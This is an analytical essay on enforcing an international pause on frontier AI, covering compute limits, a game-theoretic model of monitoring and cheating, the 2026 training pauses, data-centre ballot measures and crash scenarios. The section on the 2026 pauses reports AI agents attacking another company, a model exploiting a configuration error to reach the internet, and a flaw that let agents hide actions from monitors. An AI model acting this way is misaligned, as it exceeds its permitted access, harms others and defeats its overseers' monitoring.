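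Better algorithms make a fixed limit on compute less effective every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same capability out of reach would require lowering the treaty's 10²⁴ limit to about 10²³ after two years and cutting the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to fewer than two. If the compute needed fell by a factor of six each year, a single unmonitored H100 would be too powerful after about a year and a half.

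Without restrictions on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues support such restrictions because they doubt that this monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a state could still run a secret research programme, and developers could evade the limits on training by spreading it over many small sites.

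The research ban therefore matters as much as the chip controls. Without it, a halt might last a few years, but the limits would soon become too low to enforce.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

An agreement can also weaken if countries keep building data centres while it is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause work on more capable AI but continue to add chips. Capability, F, grows at the rate

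dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is a country's total compute, x is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and φ(F) is how productive research is with the AI it already has. Gan sets ε at ½, so research with four times the compute goes twice as fast. He also assumes compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause would run twice as fast as one that starts at the beginning, and one that starts two years in would run four times as fast.

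In his main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns most of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. During the pause neither country's AI improves, but the follower's compute keeps growing. If the follower starts cheating after one year of the pause, it needs 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and resume its own development.

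Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. He gives a country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, both countries race and the cheater gets 1. If p is the chance of timely discovery, cheating scores 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so p must be at least 32% for cheating to score less than keeping the agreement.

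The less time there is to discover a secret programme, the more each country has to spend on monitoring to reach 32%. The agreement is worth 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will spend more than that:

| Months into the pause | Time to discover cheating | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Barely |
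| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. This falls to 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to restart its programme after discovering cheating, and to 10.9 months if it needs two. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would stay worthwhile for 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worthwhile.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. They also depend on a brief lead being valuable in itself. In his example, the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after it restarts.

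The required chance of discovery, 32%, also looks too low for the danger that MIRI has in mind, because a country that cheated would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take 5.2 points from each country at the start of the pause, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. A government would accept that loss only if it feared a race much more than the governments in Gan's example do.

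Slower growth in compute would make the agreement last longer. In Gan's version with two equally advanced countries, where a secret programme needs a year's progress to gain a decisive lead, the agreement lasts 12.4 months. By his formula, it would last about 22 months if compute doubled every year instead of every six months. If compute didn't grow, the time available to discover a secret programme wouldn't shrink. A pause would therefore be easier to maintain if it also limited chip production, as Scher and colleagues propose.

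### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading developer can stop training quickly. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The new security rules caused significant costs and delays, and the extra monitoring added about 20% to the compute for the work it covered.

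In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

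These pauses are weak evidence that companies would accept a long halt. They were short, and a two-week pause sets a developer back less against its rivals than a two-year pause would. Each company also decided for itself when to resume.

OpenAI's experience also shows that monitoring is difficult even when a company cooperates. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

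In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a broader slowdown. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators even if no other company did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. As the contest models would predict, neither company promised to slow down alone.

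On 14 September, the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell and those of its biggest customers rose. If investors were reacting to Amodei, those customers' shareholders might accept a halt that applied to everyone. Nvidia and the neoclouds would have much more to lose.

The American government has shown no interest in imposing a halt. Trump has promised to make the United States the "AI capital of the world", and said in September that the country wouldn't slow down, according to the Associated Press. The accord that he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios, but that is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into data centres.

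### The votes on data centres

American voters are more willing than their government to restrict the industry. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Thornton and Ford's *Only one town out of dozens voted in favor of data centres* reports that about three quarters of voters there rejected a measure to slow industrial projects after the mayor and the chamber of commerce opposed it. Other trackers count up to 47 measures nationwide, with similar results.

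The technology industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group's count reported in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The industry side still lost, which shows that the side with more lobbying money doesn't always win when voters decide directly. But people were mainly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and a company could answer many of those objections by building somewhere else.

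So far, local bans have had little effect on data centre construction. More than 300 bans have delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts of capacity by 2027. State law often protects projects already approved. The National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents if fewer new ones compete with them.

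The new limits could matter more for the next generation of models. A common one caps a site at 25 megawatts, enough for about 25,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take 19 months to train Grok 4. Some of the limits last only 180 days, but Kansas voters approved a ten-year ban, which only another public vote can lift, on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

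State and federal moratoriums would have a larger effect. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants to immediately stop new data-centre projects in the state, which has more than 400 data centres. At least 47 candidates who supported a federal moratorium won seats in Congress, according to *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an analysis by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Those 47 seats are only about 9% of Congress, and Trump could veto a bill.

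Even a national moratorium on data center construction wouldn't stop training, because developers could still use the chips they had and build abroad. The moratorium would slow the growth of American compute without slowing China's, so officials worried about China would probably oppose it unless China accepted a similar limit.

### Whether a crash would make a halt easier

A crash would remove some of the opposition to a halt. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and he warns that governments will find it costly to stop a technology on which so much investment depends. After a crash, investors would already have taken many of the losses that a halt would cause, and the surviving companies would have less to spend on politics. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 midterms, according to Mother Jones, and might spend less if his shares in SpaceX and his other companies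 collapsed.

Governments would also have fewer developers to deal with, but this would help less than it seems. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a halt has always depended mainly on Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the large Chinese companies.

Slower growth in compute would bring the greatest technical benefit. It would give countries more time to discover a secret programme, as in Gan's model. Researchers would also run fewer experiments and probably improve algorithms more slowly, so the limits on training wouldn't have to fall as fast.

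But a crash could also scatter chips among owners that governments don't know about. If bankrupt companies sold 5% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to buyers who kept no public records, the number unaccounted for would rise from about one million to two million. If Alphabet or Microsoft bought them instead, inspectors would have fewer owners to watch.

A crash that hurt American companies more than Chinese ones would make the rivals more equal, which could rule out an agreement. If the follower in Gan's example had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At his original monitoring cost, the two countries would never find a pause worthwhile, but at half that cost they could.

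Rescues would give governments their own reasons to oppose a halt. A government that had guaranteed a developer's loans would lose money if a ban on training drove the developer into default. A government that had rescued a developer to protect national security would be especially reluctant to let foreign inspectors stop the developer's work. Officials might also decide that a halt was unnecessary because the crash had already slowed AI development.

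Whether a crash helped would therefore depend partly on what governments did before it. Barnett recommends that they start tracking AI chips now and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. If governments waited until companies failed, they would have to trace chips that creditors had already sold to the highest bidders.
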